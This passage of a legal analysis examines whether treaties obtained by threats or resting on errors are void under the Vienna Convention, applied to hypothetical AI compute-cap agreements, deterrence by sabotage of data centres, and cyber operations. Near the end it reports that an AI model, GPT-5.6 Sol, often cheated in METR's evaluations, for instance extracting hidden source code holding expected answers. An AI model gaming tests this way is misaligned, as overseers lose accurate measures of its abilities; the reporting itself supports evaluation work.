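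As Urbanová recounts, the court treated this as a vague charge of duress. It said there could be little doubt that, under contemporary law, "an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void". It found this rule implied in the Charter and recognised in Article 52, although the Convention was not yet in force. But it refused to consider so serious an accusation based on a general claim without evidence, so Iceland's argument failed.

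Judge Fitzmaurice, the former rapporteur, added that Iceland had gained most from the agreement. That is some evidence against coercion, but a state can sign because of a threat and still get good terms. Judge Padilla Nervo dissented and objected to the demand for documents specifying what force Britain had used. In his view, a great power can put pressure on a small one in many ways, and the mere presence of the Royal Navy inside the fishery limits could have been enough pressure.

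C could use this judgment against a state outside the Convention, such as the United States, because the court treated the rule as general international law. The judgment would help C less with the warship that nobody mentioned, because C would have to give the court more evidence than Iceland did, such as the ship's orders or a record of what A's officials said about it.

### Void even if the victim stays silent

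In most national legal systems, a contract signed under duress is only voidable. Article 52 makes a coerced treaty void because the rule is also meant to remove an incentive for war. An aggressor has less to gain from attacking if it cannot turn its advantage into a valid treaty. Because the whole treaty is void, C would also lose any benefits in it, such as cheap access to AI services that A had promised in return for joining. An aggressor must still stop fighting, because that duty does not depend on the treaty.

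A government may still choose to comply with a void treaty. According to Rasmussen, the US Department of Justice advised in 1981 that the agreements with Iran over the American hostages were probably void under Article 52, but President Reagan complied with them anyway.

In theory, silence cannot make such a treaty valid either. But in 2007 the ICJ dismissed Nicaragua's argument that coercion had invalidated a treaty with Colombia, because Nicaragua had treated the treaty as valid for more than fifty years without contesting it. Urbanová finds this reasoning unconvincing, and it is unconvincing if the treaty was void from the start, because Nicaragua then had no treaty to accept. Judge Bennouna also thought the court should have examined the claim more closely. Still, a government in C would be safer assuming that decades of cooperation would damage its case, whatever Article 45 says about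 silence.

### Threatening the person who signs

Article 51 covers threats against a state's representative personally. In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to a night meeting in Berlin and demanded that he place Bohemia and Moravia under German protection. *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State* quotes the French ambassador's account, in which Göring and Ribbentrop chased Hácha and his foreign minister around the table where the documents lay and pushed pens into their hands. Waldock later said that the Germans had locked the Czechoslovak signatories up without food and threatened them until they signed. France and the Soviet Union immediately disputed the treaty's validity.

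Hitler threatened Hácha personally and also threatened to bomb Prague. Lawyers now treat these threats separately. The threat against Hácha falls under Article 51, which protects the representative as a private individual with a life, a family and a reputation. A threat to bomb the country's cities falls under Article 52, however frightened the representative may be. Before the Charter, this distinction could decide a case, because coercion made a treaty void only if it was directed at the negotiator. Lawyers therefore tended to describe attacks on states as attacks on individuals. Japan's 1905 treaty with Korea became a standard example of personal coercion because the Japanese had surrounded the chamber where the emperor and his ministers were meeting.

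Article 51 covers threats against a state's representative, whether or not they involve armed force. If A's intelligence service threatens to publish a C minister's private messages, or to harm her son, her consent has no legal effect. The threat can come from anyone, including another state or a private group, but it must coerce whoever gives the state's final consent. If the minister signs out of fear and C's parliament then freely ratifies the agreement, C has no claim under Article 51. If someone threatens the parliament, it is unclear how many of its members must be affected. The commentary suggests a minimum proportion but cites no practice that would establish what it is.

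### Fifty-five peace agreements

Rasmussen also examined whether states have obeyed the rule against coerced treaties. He collected fifty-five peace agreements from forty-one conflicts, from the treaties that ended the Second World War up to 2023. He started with an academic database of wars, added twenty-two conflicts that it omitted, and searched the United Nations Treaty Series and other sources for an agreement ending each one. He counted only formal written agreements between states, which excluded the Korean armistice because military commanders had concluded it.

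He then recorded who had used force unlawfully and who had made concessions. For twenty-two agreements, he relied on a finding by a body such as the ICJ, the Security Council or the General Assembly that force had been used unlawfully. For another twenty-four, he made the judgement himself by asking which state first used force outside its recognised borders and whether that state was credibly defending its own territory. He could not identify a plausible violation for the remaining nine.

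Control of territory changed in thirty-eight of the fifty-five cases, but legal title passed in only twenty-four. Of those, twelve left the border to a commission or later adjudication, five were part of the settlement of the Second World War, and four gave territory to newly independent states. In the remaining three, existing states transferred territory directly by treaty. Spain ceded land around Ifni to Morocco in 1958, the Netherlands gave up western New Guinea to Indonesia in 1962, and Iraq accepted Iranian claims in 1990.

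Other concessions to aggressors were also rare. Twenty-four agreements contained military or political commitments, and Rasmussen found that in four of them the commitments arguably favoured the state that had used unlawful force. One was the Moscow Protocol, which the Soviet Union imposed on Czechoslovakia after invading it in 1968 and later repudiated under Gorbachev. The others were the 2002 Luanda Agreement between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the two Minsk agreements between Russia and Ukraine in 2014 and 2015. No international body has annulled any of the fifty-five agreements under Article 52, and no party to them has formally asked for annulment.

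Rasmussen presents the study as descriptive and warns that wars of conquest may have declined for other reasons. There have also been few occasions to use the rule. Urbanová cites Gregory Fox's count of seven final agreements ending international conflicts since 1990, compared with sixty-three for conflicts within states. The international count could be low because aggressors do not bother to demand treaties that would be void, or because they seldom win.

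The sample also leaves out treaties that a state signed to avoid being attacked, because it covers only agreements that ended a conflict. This gap matters for AI agreements because a study like this one would miss a case in which A threatened to bomb C and C joined before any fighting began.

### A settlement for Ukraine

The current debate about coerced treaties mostly concerns Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Vienna Convention, and the UN General Assembly has condemned Russia's 2022 invasion as aggression. Urbanová, who teaches international law in Prague, considers Russia's claims of self-defence either unsupported or based on a vague and distant threat. Russia and Ukraine had not concluded a settlement when she and Rasmussen published their analyses in 2025, so both analyses discuss hypothetical terms.

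Both argue that Ukraine could not validly cede territory in exchange for an end to the attack. Rasmussen argues that a treaty would also be invalid if it required Ukraine to shrink its army, stay out of NATO or change its internal politics to suit Russia. An AI agreement would likewise limit what a state may build and do at home, so by his reasoning C could rely on Article 52 even if A and B never asked for land.

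A ceasefire alone would probably be lawful because Russia already has a duty to stop fighting. Rasmussen compares this with Kashmir, where India and Pakistan observe a ceasefire line without giving up their claims. Terms that Ukraine imposed on Russia through lawful self-defence would be valid too. A treaty in which Ukraine made concessions might also be valid if a long and stable ceasefire had come first.

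The strongest objection to voiding coerced treaties is that it could prolong a war. A losing state may want to make a concession to save lives, but its enemy has less reason to stop fighting if the concession would be void. Urbanová accepts that this may happen and calls it ironic. Rasmussen, who wants states to reject coerced treaties together, answers that concessions encourage further attacks, as they did after Munich and Minsk, and that each exception makes the rule a weaker deterrent.

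Munich and Minsk are memorable failures, but they don't show how often concessions fail. Rasmussen's own sample contains too few concessions to aggressors to settle that question. His point about deterrence is better, though acting on it would leave Ukrainians with much of the burden of protecting other countries.

### An agreement with Iran

Najandimanesh applies the same rule to a possible agreement between the United States and Iran. He describes American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, a much larger operation that began on 28 February 2026, and an American naval blockade after the ceasefire. American officials said they were negotiating a "very good deal", but warned that they might attack refineries, bridges, steelworks and power plants if Iran refused their conditions. Asked what he would do without a deal, Trump reportedly said he would bomb Iran the next day. When the article appeared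 on 1 July 2026, the two governments had reportedly reached only a preliminary framework, with sixty days to negotiate a final settlement.

Najandimanesh teaches at a university in Tehran, and his account follows Iran's view of events. He calls the nuclear sites the United States bombed "peaceful" and does not examine whether the United States or Israel could claim self-defence. If either had a good claim, Article 52 might not apply. He concludes, more cautiously than his title suggests, that an eventual agreement would be void only if unlawful force decisively influenced Iran's consent.

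The public threats would be useful evidence, because they link bombing to a refusal to sign far more openly than anything Iceland showed the court. But the United States had been using sanctions to seek a new nuclear agreement since 2018, so it could argue that economic pressure finally worked. Iran could reply that it had endured those sanctions for years and changed its position only after the bombing. The force would look less decisive if the final agreement contained roughly what Iran had offered before the war than if it contained terms Iran had always refused.

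The debate over Iran is closer to the AI case than the debate over Ukraine is, because the demands concern what a state may build and who may inspect it, and the threats are aimed at industry and power supplies. If A and B told C to accept the compute cap or lose its power stations, C could make almost the same argument.

### Can the Security Council rescue a coerced treaty?

A treaty obtained by force can be valid if the Security Council authorised the force in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council's later approval can also make a treaty valid when the force used to obtain it was unlawful.

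Kosovo is the main example. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 without the Council's authorisation, after Yugoslavia refused to sign the Rambouillet agreement. On 9 June, Yugoslavia signed the Kumanovo agreement, which contained some similar terms. It required Yugoslavia to withdraw its forces from Kosovo and made the suspension of NATO's air strikes depend on Yugoslavia's compliance. Urbanová considers it reasonable to argue that the agreement met the conditions of Article 52, but the Council endorsed it on 10 June. The Council also endorsed the second Minsk agreement in 2015, although Ukraine had arguably signed it because of unlawful Russian force.

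Rasmussen takes such cases as evidence that the Council can authorise force retrospectively and so save the treaty. He admits that this might tempt states to attack first and seek approval later. Urbanová argues that the Council cannot save the treaty, because a treaty rests on consent and the Council cannot consent on a state's behalf. She also follows Fox in distinguishing the Council's power to impose obligations of its own from a supposed power to revive a void treaty. Her argument is stronger in principle, but the practice is ambiguous, since the Council may only have wanted the fighting to end and formed no view on Article 52. Rasmussen and Urbanová agree that the Council could not validate an annexation, because the ban on annexing territory by force is a peremptory norm.

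That limit would not help C, since a compute cap takes no territory. If A and B were the United States and China, both permanent members of the Council, neither would veto a resolution endorsing the agreement they had forced on C. On Rasmussen's view, such a resolution might make C's accession valid. On Urbanová's view it could not, but the Council might be able to use its own powers to order C to accept the same limits. C would then have to obey the cap even though it had a good argument that the treaty was void.

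## Would a threat to attack AI data centres count?

A state could pressure another to accept limits on AI by threatening to attack its data centres. Two published proposals for stopping dangerous AI projects rely on threats of this kind. If states negotiated a treaty under either proposal, some would know that refusing could lead to sabotage or a missile strike. Whether Article 52 of the Vienna Convention would void the treaty depends largely on whether such an attack is a use of force and whether the attacker could justify it as self-defence.

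### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the first proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If one state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals have reason to fear that it will use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to respond by sabotaging the project, and expect the prospect of sabotage to deter every government from racing.

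They consider this the default situation already, because data centres are hard to protect. Nobody can defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one can take three to five times as long to build. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying and goes on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres or their power supply. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but want data centres built far from cities in case they are wrong.

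*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states might avoid provocative AI development because they fear sabotage, so nobody may need to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM can work without lengthy treaty negotiations, but they also see it as a way to obtain agreements. They expect states to break AI treaties that have no threat of force behind them. In their view, a state that can sabotage a rival's project has "leverage to demand transparency measures", such as inspections. A rival that signs an inspection treaty because of this leverage has a good argument that the threat of sabotage procured the treaty.

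The nuclear comparison does little to show that a MAIM threat is lawful. The standard nuclear threat is to retaliate against an attacker, which the UN Charter may allow. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first at a project inside another country. Even if some nuclear deterrence is lawful, as the ICJ accepted, a state relying on MAIM would still have to explain why striking first was lawful.

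### What Article XII permits

The second proposal, Article XII of the MIRI draft, would make the threat part of the agreement. It would let a party act on "credible evidence" that anyone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement's main limits, or imminently intends to. The target could be a party or a holdout state. Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, all of which must be "necessary and proportionate".

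The article contains some real restraints. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to change a regime or take territory. But the party does not need anyone's permission to act. The Executive Council only reviews the action, and the other parties promise not to treat a compliant action as aggression.

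The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter (not Article 51 of the Vienna Convention, which covers threats to a state's representative) as its legal basis. It adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the danger.

There are two versions of Article XII. The quotations here come from the paper by Scher and colleagues, and the other version is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligence. The substance is the same and the permission to attack is identical, but the website's version gives the supervising bodies different names and requires the Executive Council to report its reviews to a Conference of the Parties. It also uses "shall" for most of the conditions on protective actions, while the paper mostly uses the present tense. "Shall" is the usual treaty word for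 a duty, so the website's limits are a little harder to dismiss as description.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They made theirs explicit because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and want states to understand the incentives. Explicit wording would also help a state that later pleads coercion, because it could quote the text instead of having to prove what an ambassador said in private.

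### When is a cyber operation a use of force?

A missile or drone strike on a data centre in another country is plainly a use of force, even if a private company owns the building. Iranian drones hit three Amazon cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, in what Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026) calls the first deliberate wartime attack on a cloud centre. Just Security's legal analysis of the strikes concludes that Iran's bombardment undeniably began an armed conflict with both countries, but leaves aside whether Iran could claim self-defence. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's main internet company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. So a threat to bomb a data centre would be credible, and it would be unlawful unless an exception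 applied.

Cyber operations are harder to classify because they can do great damage or almost none. Most governments that have addressed the issue compare an operation's "scale and effects" with those of a conventional attack. The ICJ first used that phrase in 1986 to identify an "armed attack", the kind of force that lets a state defend itself. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, later applied the test to the lower threshold of a "use of force". Michael Schmitt, who directed the study, traces this development in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. The manual also lists factors to weigh, including the operation's target and military character, and how severe, immediate and direct the harm is.

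Governments broadly agree that a cyber operation causing physical destruction can count as a use of force. In *Use of force*, a collection of national positions from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), Israel gives the example of hacking a railway's controls so that trains collide. A scenario in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, is closer to an attack on AI data centres. In it, one state's armed forces destroy another's military servers, which will take months and a lot of money to replace. Even this operation only "may" be unlawful force, depending on the damage and how far it disrupts military communications.

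States disagree about whether an operation that stops a system working without breaking it can be a use of force. Italy calls such cases controversial but thinks they could count if they interrupt essential services. Ireland would include significant impairment of critical infrastructure. Norway goes further and says that sabotage of a country's banking system might qualify if it caused widespread economic harm. France considers who carried out the operation and what they intended, as well as its effects. Little state practice supports the wider positions. CCDCOE found that, as of 2022, no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had called it a use of force.

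This matters for AI because the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would often leave the hardware intact. The table applies the states' positions to Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder.

| Action against an AI project | Main harm | Is it a use of force? |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on developers or copying a model | Lost secrets | No |
| Secretly degrading a training run | A weaker model, wasted time and money | Not if force requires physical damage; doubtful even on the wider view |
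| Shutting down a data centre without damaging it | Lost computing, perhaps lost public services | Disputed; the case is much better if hospitals, banks or power systems fail |
| Destroying chips, cooling or power equipment by cyber means | Physical damage | Probably, if the damage is serious |
| Striking a data centre with missiles | Physical damage, perhaps deaths | Yes |

A state that suffers the sabotage in the second row may struggle to show that it counts as force. A ruined training run could set a developer back by months and end its chance of leading the field, which may matter more to its government than losing a few servers. But the scale-and-effects test compares the harm with that done by bombs and shells, and a model that performs worse than expected is not much like that kind of damage. The state would have a better argument if the run was training a model for the armed forces,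 because the target would then be military.

Sabotage that falls short of force can still be illegal. Thailand took this position in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, and Ireland says that such an operation may be an unlawful intervention or a breach of sovereignty. The victim could demand that the operation stop and claim compensation, but it could not rely on Article 52 to get out of a treaty.

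A covert operation makes a poor threat because the other government has to know what it risks by refusing. Japan describes a threat of force as a state showing that it intends to use force unless another accepts its demands. Finland says that a threatened cyberattack can breach the UN Charter if the threat is "sufficiently precise" and aimed at another state. A general statement that reckless AI projects invite sabotage probably wouldn't meet Finland's test, but a private message naming a data centre and a deadline probably would, provided the threatened attack is serious enough to count as force.

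### Can a state defend itself against an AI project?

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* examines cyber sabotage of a rival's AI development under the exceptions to the ban on force. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen explored the same subject in a 2023 book chapter on slowing China's progress. *Attacking Big Data* describes self-defence as a response to an "actual or imminent" armed attack, which a rival's lead in technology is not.

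Training a model is not an armed attack, a term most governments reserve for the gravest uses of force. CCDCOE's *Self defence* calls the United States an outlier for holding that any illegal use of force gives the victim a right of self-defence. Even under the American view, training a model would not create that right, because a company that trains a model in its own country has not used force against anyone. A defender of Article XII therefore has to argue that an attack is coming.

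Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the British lawyer Ian Brownlie read those words strictly, as ruling out earlier action. Yoram Dinstein is slightly less strict and would let a state intercept an attack that the enemy has already set in motion, such as a fleet on its way to bomb a harbour. Neither view would justify bombing a data centre because of a training run.

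The anticipatory view allows force against an imminent attack. Its supporters, including Derek Bowett, point out that Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right, which they take to include the older customary right to act before an attack begins. They usually cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no other choice and no time to deliberate. Israel accepts self-defence against an imminent cyber attack, and Australia takes a similar position. But according to Schmitt, governments have not settled how early a state may act.

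It would be hard to show that an AI project meets Webster's test. Before an attack, the developer would have to finish the system, the system would have to work as rival states feared, and a government would have to decide to use it against them. Any of these steps might never happen. Self-defence fits even less well if the fear is that the developer will lose control of the system, because then no state is planning an attack. That fear is closer to the fear of a nuclear accident. International law allows a plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers. But under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, and most lawyers think the ban on aggression is one.

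Scher and colleagues need a wider rule, and there is a plausible case for one. If a superintelligent system could defeat every defence within days, a state that waited until an attack was imminent would have waited too long. Schmitt has argued in other work that a state may act in its last window for effective self-defence, even if the attack is some way off. The Bush administration's 2002 national security strategy also called for a broader idea of imminence to deal with weapons of mass destruction. For superintelligence, the last window might close while the system is still in training.

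Schmitt's argument still assumes an enemy that has committed itself to attack, and a developer that simply wants the best model has not. The estimated risk is also far from the near-certainty that lawyers usually have in mind when they call an attack imminent. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, which is still an excellent reason to negotiate limits. A breach of the compute cap does not prove much by itself either, since DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the cap and its release did not threaten anyone's survival.

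A rule broad enough to cover AI would probably cover other weapons too. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both plans could have been defended on the grounds that the chance to act would soon be lost. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

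Scher and colleagues cite more recent cases, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that powerful states will attack technology they fear, but not that other states accept such attacks as lawful. A state that denies responsibility for a cyber operation, for instance, is hardly claiming a legal right to carry it out. Under current law, the self-defence argument in Article XII therefore probably fails unless the AI project is part of preparations for an actual attack.

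### What a treaty can authorise

Even if their agreement permits protective actions, States A and B cannot rely on it instead of a general right of self-defence when they act against a state outside the agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. A and B can promise not to punish each other for bombing State C's data centres, but that promise does not remove C's right not to be bombed.

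Article 103 of the Charter leads to the same result. If a UN member's duties under the Charter conflict with its duties under another agreement, the Charter prevails. Even if A points out that Article XII only permits an attack and so creates no conflicting duty, B's permission does not release A from the duty it owes C under the Charter.

The permission could even make the whole agreement void. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm, and the International Law Commission gave a treaty contemplating unlawful force as an example. If Article XII authorises unlawful attacks on holdouts, a court could not strike out that article and keep the compute cap. A and B would reply that the article refers to self-defence and should be read as permitting only what the Charter allows. A court that wanted to save the agreement might well accept this, although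 the words about pre-emptive action make that reading harder to support.

Consent is different for a state that has joined the agreement. A government can invite foreign troops onto its territory, and Australia and the Netherlands both list the territorial state's consent as a lawful basis for force. Brazil recognises only self-defence and Security Council authorisation as exceptions to the ban on force, but many lawyers would reconcile these positions by saying that force used with a state's consent is not force against that state.

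It is less clear whether a state can consent years in advance to an attack that it will oppose when the time comes. There is some state practice on advance consent to intervention. The African Union's founding treaty lets the organisation intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved a right to take action to restore Cyprus's constitutional order, and Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974. Cyprus has always denied that "action" included military force.

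Supporters of Article XII can argue that a state may accept this risk in return for the same power over others. But the African Union acts only after its assembly has decided to, while under the MIRI draft a single rival could bomb a party based on its own assessment of the evidence. The ICJ also accepted in 2005 that Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without any formalities. That consent did not depend on a treaty, so the case does not settle the matter, but it suggests that courts would be reluctant to let an attacker rely on earlier consent when the government it is attacking now objects.

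Article XV of the draft goes further, providing that a state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions". The draft would be treating the consent the state gave as a party as permanent, even though it is no longer a party. If force procured the state's accession, its advance consent is void along with everything else it agreed to.

### Three threats against State C

Suppose first that C has not joined the agreement. A's ambassador says that A will destroy C's data centres with missiles unless C joins by the end of the month, and C joins.

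C's accession would very probably be void, because A has threatened armed force and tied the threat to C's signature. A's claim of self-defence is especially weak because C has no project to build superintelligence, only chips that someone might one day use to build it. Article XII would not permit the strike without credible evidence of such a project. If C were secretly hosting one, the most disputable step would be how broad the right of self-defence is, and A would still need the wider rule to win. Otherwise A would do better to argue about causation, claiming that C joined for the benefits or because of sanctions.

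In the second version, A threatens to disable the data centres with a cyberattack. The result depends on what "disable" means. If A makes clear that it will ruin the chips, C has a good case, because most governments would look at the physical damage and not at how it was caused. If A threatens only to interrupt training, C will probably lose, because its cluster is large enough to repeat a spoiled run the same day, even one at the cap.

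A threat to shut the data centres down for weeks without physically damaging them is the difficult case. C's accession might be void if its hospitals and banks depend on those data centres and A knew this. Ireland's and Norway's positions would support C, but a court that required physical damage would reject the claim. The most disputable step is therefore whether the operation counts as force. C would also have to show what A had threatened, which would be hard if A's ambassador had said only that the data centres "may not stay online".

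In the third version, A says nothing. C's ministers read Article XII, see that it permits attacks on holdouts, and decide to join before anyone uses it against them. C's plea of coercion would probably fail, because it is doubtful that A has made a threat. Article XII permits action against anyone who pursues superintelligence, whether or not they are a party, so it is not a demand to join or face attack, and C would remain exposed after it signed.

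C could answer that membership still offers some practical safety, because inspectors could confirm that its chips were doing harmless work, while a holdout with 200,000 unmonitored chips would always be under suspicion. C's argument would be much stronger if A and B had just bombed another holdout's data centres on weak evidence, or if their officials had begun quoting Article XII in the accession talks. A court might then treat the text and the conduct together as a threat aimed at C. Otherwise, C's better argument is that the whole agreement is void under Article 53 because it authorises unlawful force. To win on that ground, C would have to persuade a court that Article XII cannot be read consistently with the Charter.

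## Can a state escape because it misjudged what AI could do?

If State A signed a compute cap because it feared a lead that State B never had, it could plead error under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, but it would have few precedents to cite. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, observes that states rarely claim a treaty is invalid on any ground. He quotes Anthony Aust, a former British Foreign Office lawyer, who could recall only one such suggestion about an existing treaty in more than thirty-five years of practice. When the International Law Commission drafted the article on error, it found that almost all the recorded cases concerned geography, and most of those concerned maps.

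### The conditions in Article 48

The error must concern a fact or situation. The Commission left out errors of law because it thought allowing them would "dangerously weaken the stability of treaties", though it accepted that law and fact can be hard to separate. State C therefore could not escape by showing that its lawyers had misread the voting rules. A treaty also remains valid if the mistake is only in its wording. If the printed text put the cap at 10^42 FLOP instead of 10^24, the parties would correct it under Article 79.

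The state must also have assumed that the fact existed "at the time when the treaty was concluded". It is unclear which date this means for C, which joined months after A and B signed, and a developer could easily release a new model in between. Article 48 has no separate rule for states that join later, but the sensible date is that of C's own accession, because the rule protects C's consent.

The assumption must have been an essential basis of consent. The Commission notes an older case about concessions in Jerusalem, in which the judges held that a mistake about something that was not a condition of the agreement did not invalidate consent. If A thought B was six months ahead when B was only five months ahead, A would probably have signed anyway. B need not have made the same mistake, since the Commission deliberately covered errors by one party as well as shared ones.

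Under the article, a state cannot invoke an error that it contributed to or had notice of. The Commission took these two exceptions from a judgment about a temple.

### The temple on the wrong side of the line

The leading case on error is the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Cambodia v. Thailand)* (1962). In 1904 France, which conducted Cambodia's foreign relations, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that the frontier in the Dangrek mountains would follow the watershed. A joint commission was to fix the exact line. Siam lacked the means to make maps, so it asked French officers to make them, and they completed eleven in late 1907. One of these maps put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. The joint commission had stopped working by then and never approved the map.

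Siam did not object. It received fifty sets of the maps, and its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more for his provincial governors. A Thai survey in 1934–35 found that the line departed from the watershed, but Thailand did not challenge the map until 1958. Cambodia, by then independent, brought the dispute to court the following year. Thailand argued that it had never accepted the map, or that if it had, it did so only because it mistakenly believed the line followed the watershed.

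The International Court of Justice held that a state cannot plead an error if it contributed to the error, could have avoided it, or had notice that there might be one. The Siamese officials who saw the map included members of the joint commission responsible for that stretch of frontier. The line ran well north of the promontory, and the map marked the temple with its own symbol on the Cambodian side, so anyone who thought the frontier followed the cliff could see that this line did not. Siam had also chosen the French officers itself and accepted their work "without any independent investigation".

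Thailand's arguments also contradicted each other. It claimed it had believed the map was correct, which would mean it thought the temple was Cambodian. But it cited its officials' activities at the temple as proof that it had always considered the temple Thai.

Cambodia won by nine votes to three. The court did not decide where the true watershed ran, so it left open whether the map was wrong. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* argues that the map only put the treaty's watershed rule into practice, so an error could invalidate the line.

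Thailand also suggested that nobody in Siam at the time knew or cared about the temple. The court did not believe this, and added that a state cannot reopen a frontier just because the area turns out to be more important than anyone suspected. By the same reasoning, C could not escape an AI agreement just because its data centres proved to be worth ten times what it thought when it joined.

When the Commission turned the court's test into an article, it dropped the words "could have avoided it" because they would have left very few cases for the rule to cover. Those words might still matter under customary law, which would apply if C pleaded error against a state outside the Convention, such as the United States. That state could argue that custom still contains the court's stricter version, which the judges called "an established rule of law". C would answer that the states in Vienna adopted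 the milder version.

### Norway's promise about Greenland

If Norway made a mistake in the Greenland dispute, it was about the consequences of its promise. In 1919 its foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, assured Denmark orally that Norway would not obstruct Danish plans for sovereignty over all of Greenland. Denmark then extended its monopoly from the west coast to the east. According to The Barents Observer, Norway refused to confirm Ihlen's pledge in writing if this meant that Norwegians would lose the right to hunt and fish there, and Denmark went ahead, relying on the spoken pledge. In July 1931 Norway declared that it had occupied part of the east coast, and Denmark sued.

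Denmark won in the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933). The judges described Ihlen's reply as definitive and unconditional, and the Commission concluded that they had seen no relevant error. Judge Dionisio Anzilotti dissented from the result but agreed that there was no relevant error. He wrote, in a passage the Commission quotes, that a mistake must be "of an excusable character", and that a government could hardly be ignorant of the consequences of another state extending its sovereignty.

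*Dissenting Opinion of M. Anzilotti* reads Denmark's requests to foreign governments as openly seeking their agreement to an extension of Danish rule, which helps to explain why Anzilotti was so strict. If Ihlen understood the request the same way, he knew what Denmark wanted and misjudged only what Norway would lose by agreeing. C would be in a similar position if it accepted a compute cap and then found that its cloud companies could no longer compete.

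### Facts, forecasts and theories

A's belief about what B's model could do on the day they signed is a belief about a fact. The model existed, and it either could or couldn't do a week's programming without help. That is true even if nobody had tested it properly, just as a watershed has a definite course before anyone surveys it.

A might still have contributed to its own error. Suppose its analysts misread satellite images and counted B's data centres twice. B would blame A for the mistake, but if every mistake by a state's own officials ruled out a plea of error, no state could ever make one, because states form beliefs only through their officials. It is more reasonable to ask whether A was careless, for example by ignoring an analyst who had spotted the double count. Siam had not only misread a map but also commissioned it and accepted it unchecked.

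Article 48 does not cover a wrong forecast, because it requires a mistake about something the state assumed already existed when it signed. If A signed because it expected B to build superintelligence within two years, and B still has not done so after five, A was wrong about the future. A could argue that rapid progress was itself a "situation" at the time of signing, but this works only for progress that was supposed to have already happened. If A relied on false records of how fast models had been improving, it made an error of fact. If the records were accurate and progress then slowed, A made a bad prediction, and anyone who relies on a prediction knows that it may fail. Developments after signing may instead give a state grounds to leave a valid treaty, under different rules.

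Theories of risk are harder to classify. Suppose C joins because it believes no AI system trained below the cap can be dangerous. A year later, a developer trains a system below the cap that can break into power grids. C says it gave up its data centres in return for safety that the cap could not provide.

C can argue that this was an error of fact. Whether 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous system may not depend on what anyone believes, just as whether a chemical is poisonous does not depend on what chemists believe. The argument is respectable if the developer used a method that existed when C joined but whose power everyone had overlooked. If someone invented the method afterwards, C was wrong about what people would invent, which is again an error of forecasting. Calling a system "safe" also involves judging how much risk is acceptable, and no test can show that judgement to be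 factually wrong.

The MIRI draft would weaken C's case, because its restrictions on research into more efficient training make little sense unless a cap alone might fail. A state that signed those terms would struggle to claim it had no notice of that weakness.

The opposite complaint, that the cap was never needed, also fails. Suppose researchers eventually show that much larger systems would have been harmless. A state that joined because experts saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction had already accepted that extinction would probably not happen. It joined to guard against that risk, so the absence of a disaster does not prove that it made a mistake.

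### Measurements that carry a warning

A state that pleads an error about a model's abilities will usually have relied on someone's tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The assessment's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

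GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same test software. The evaluation result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
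|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
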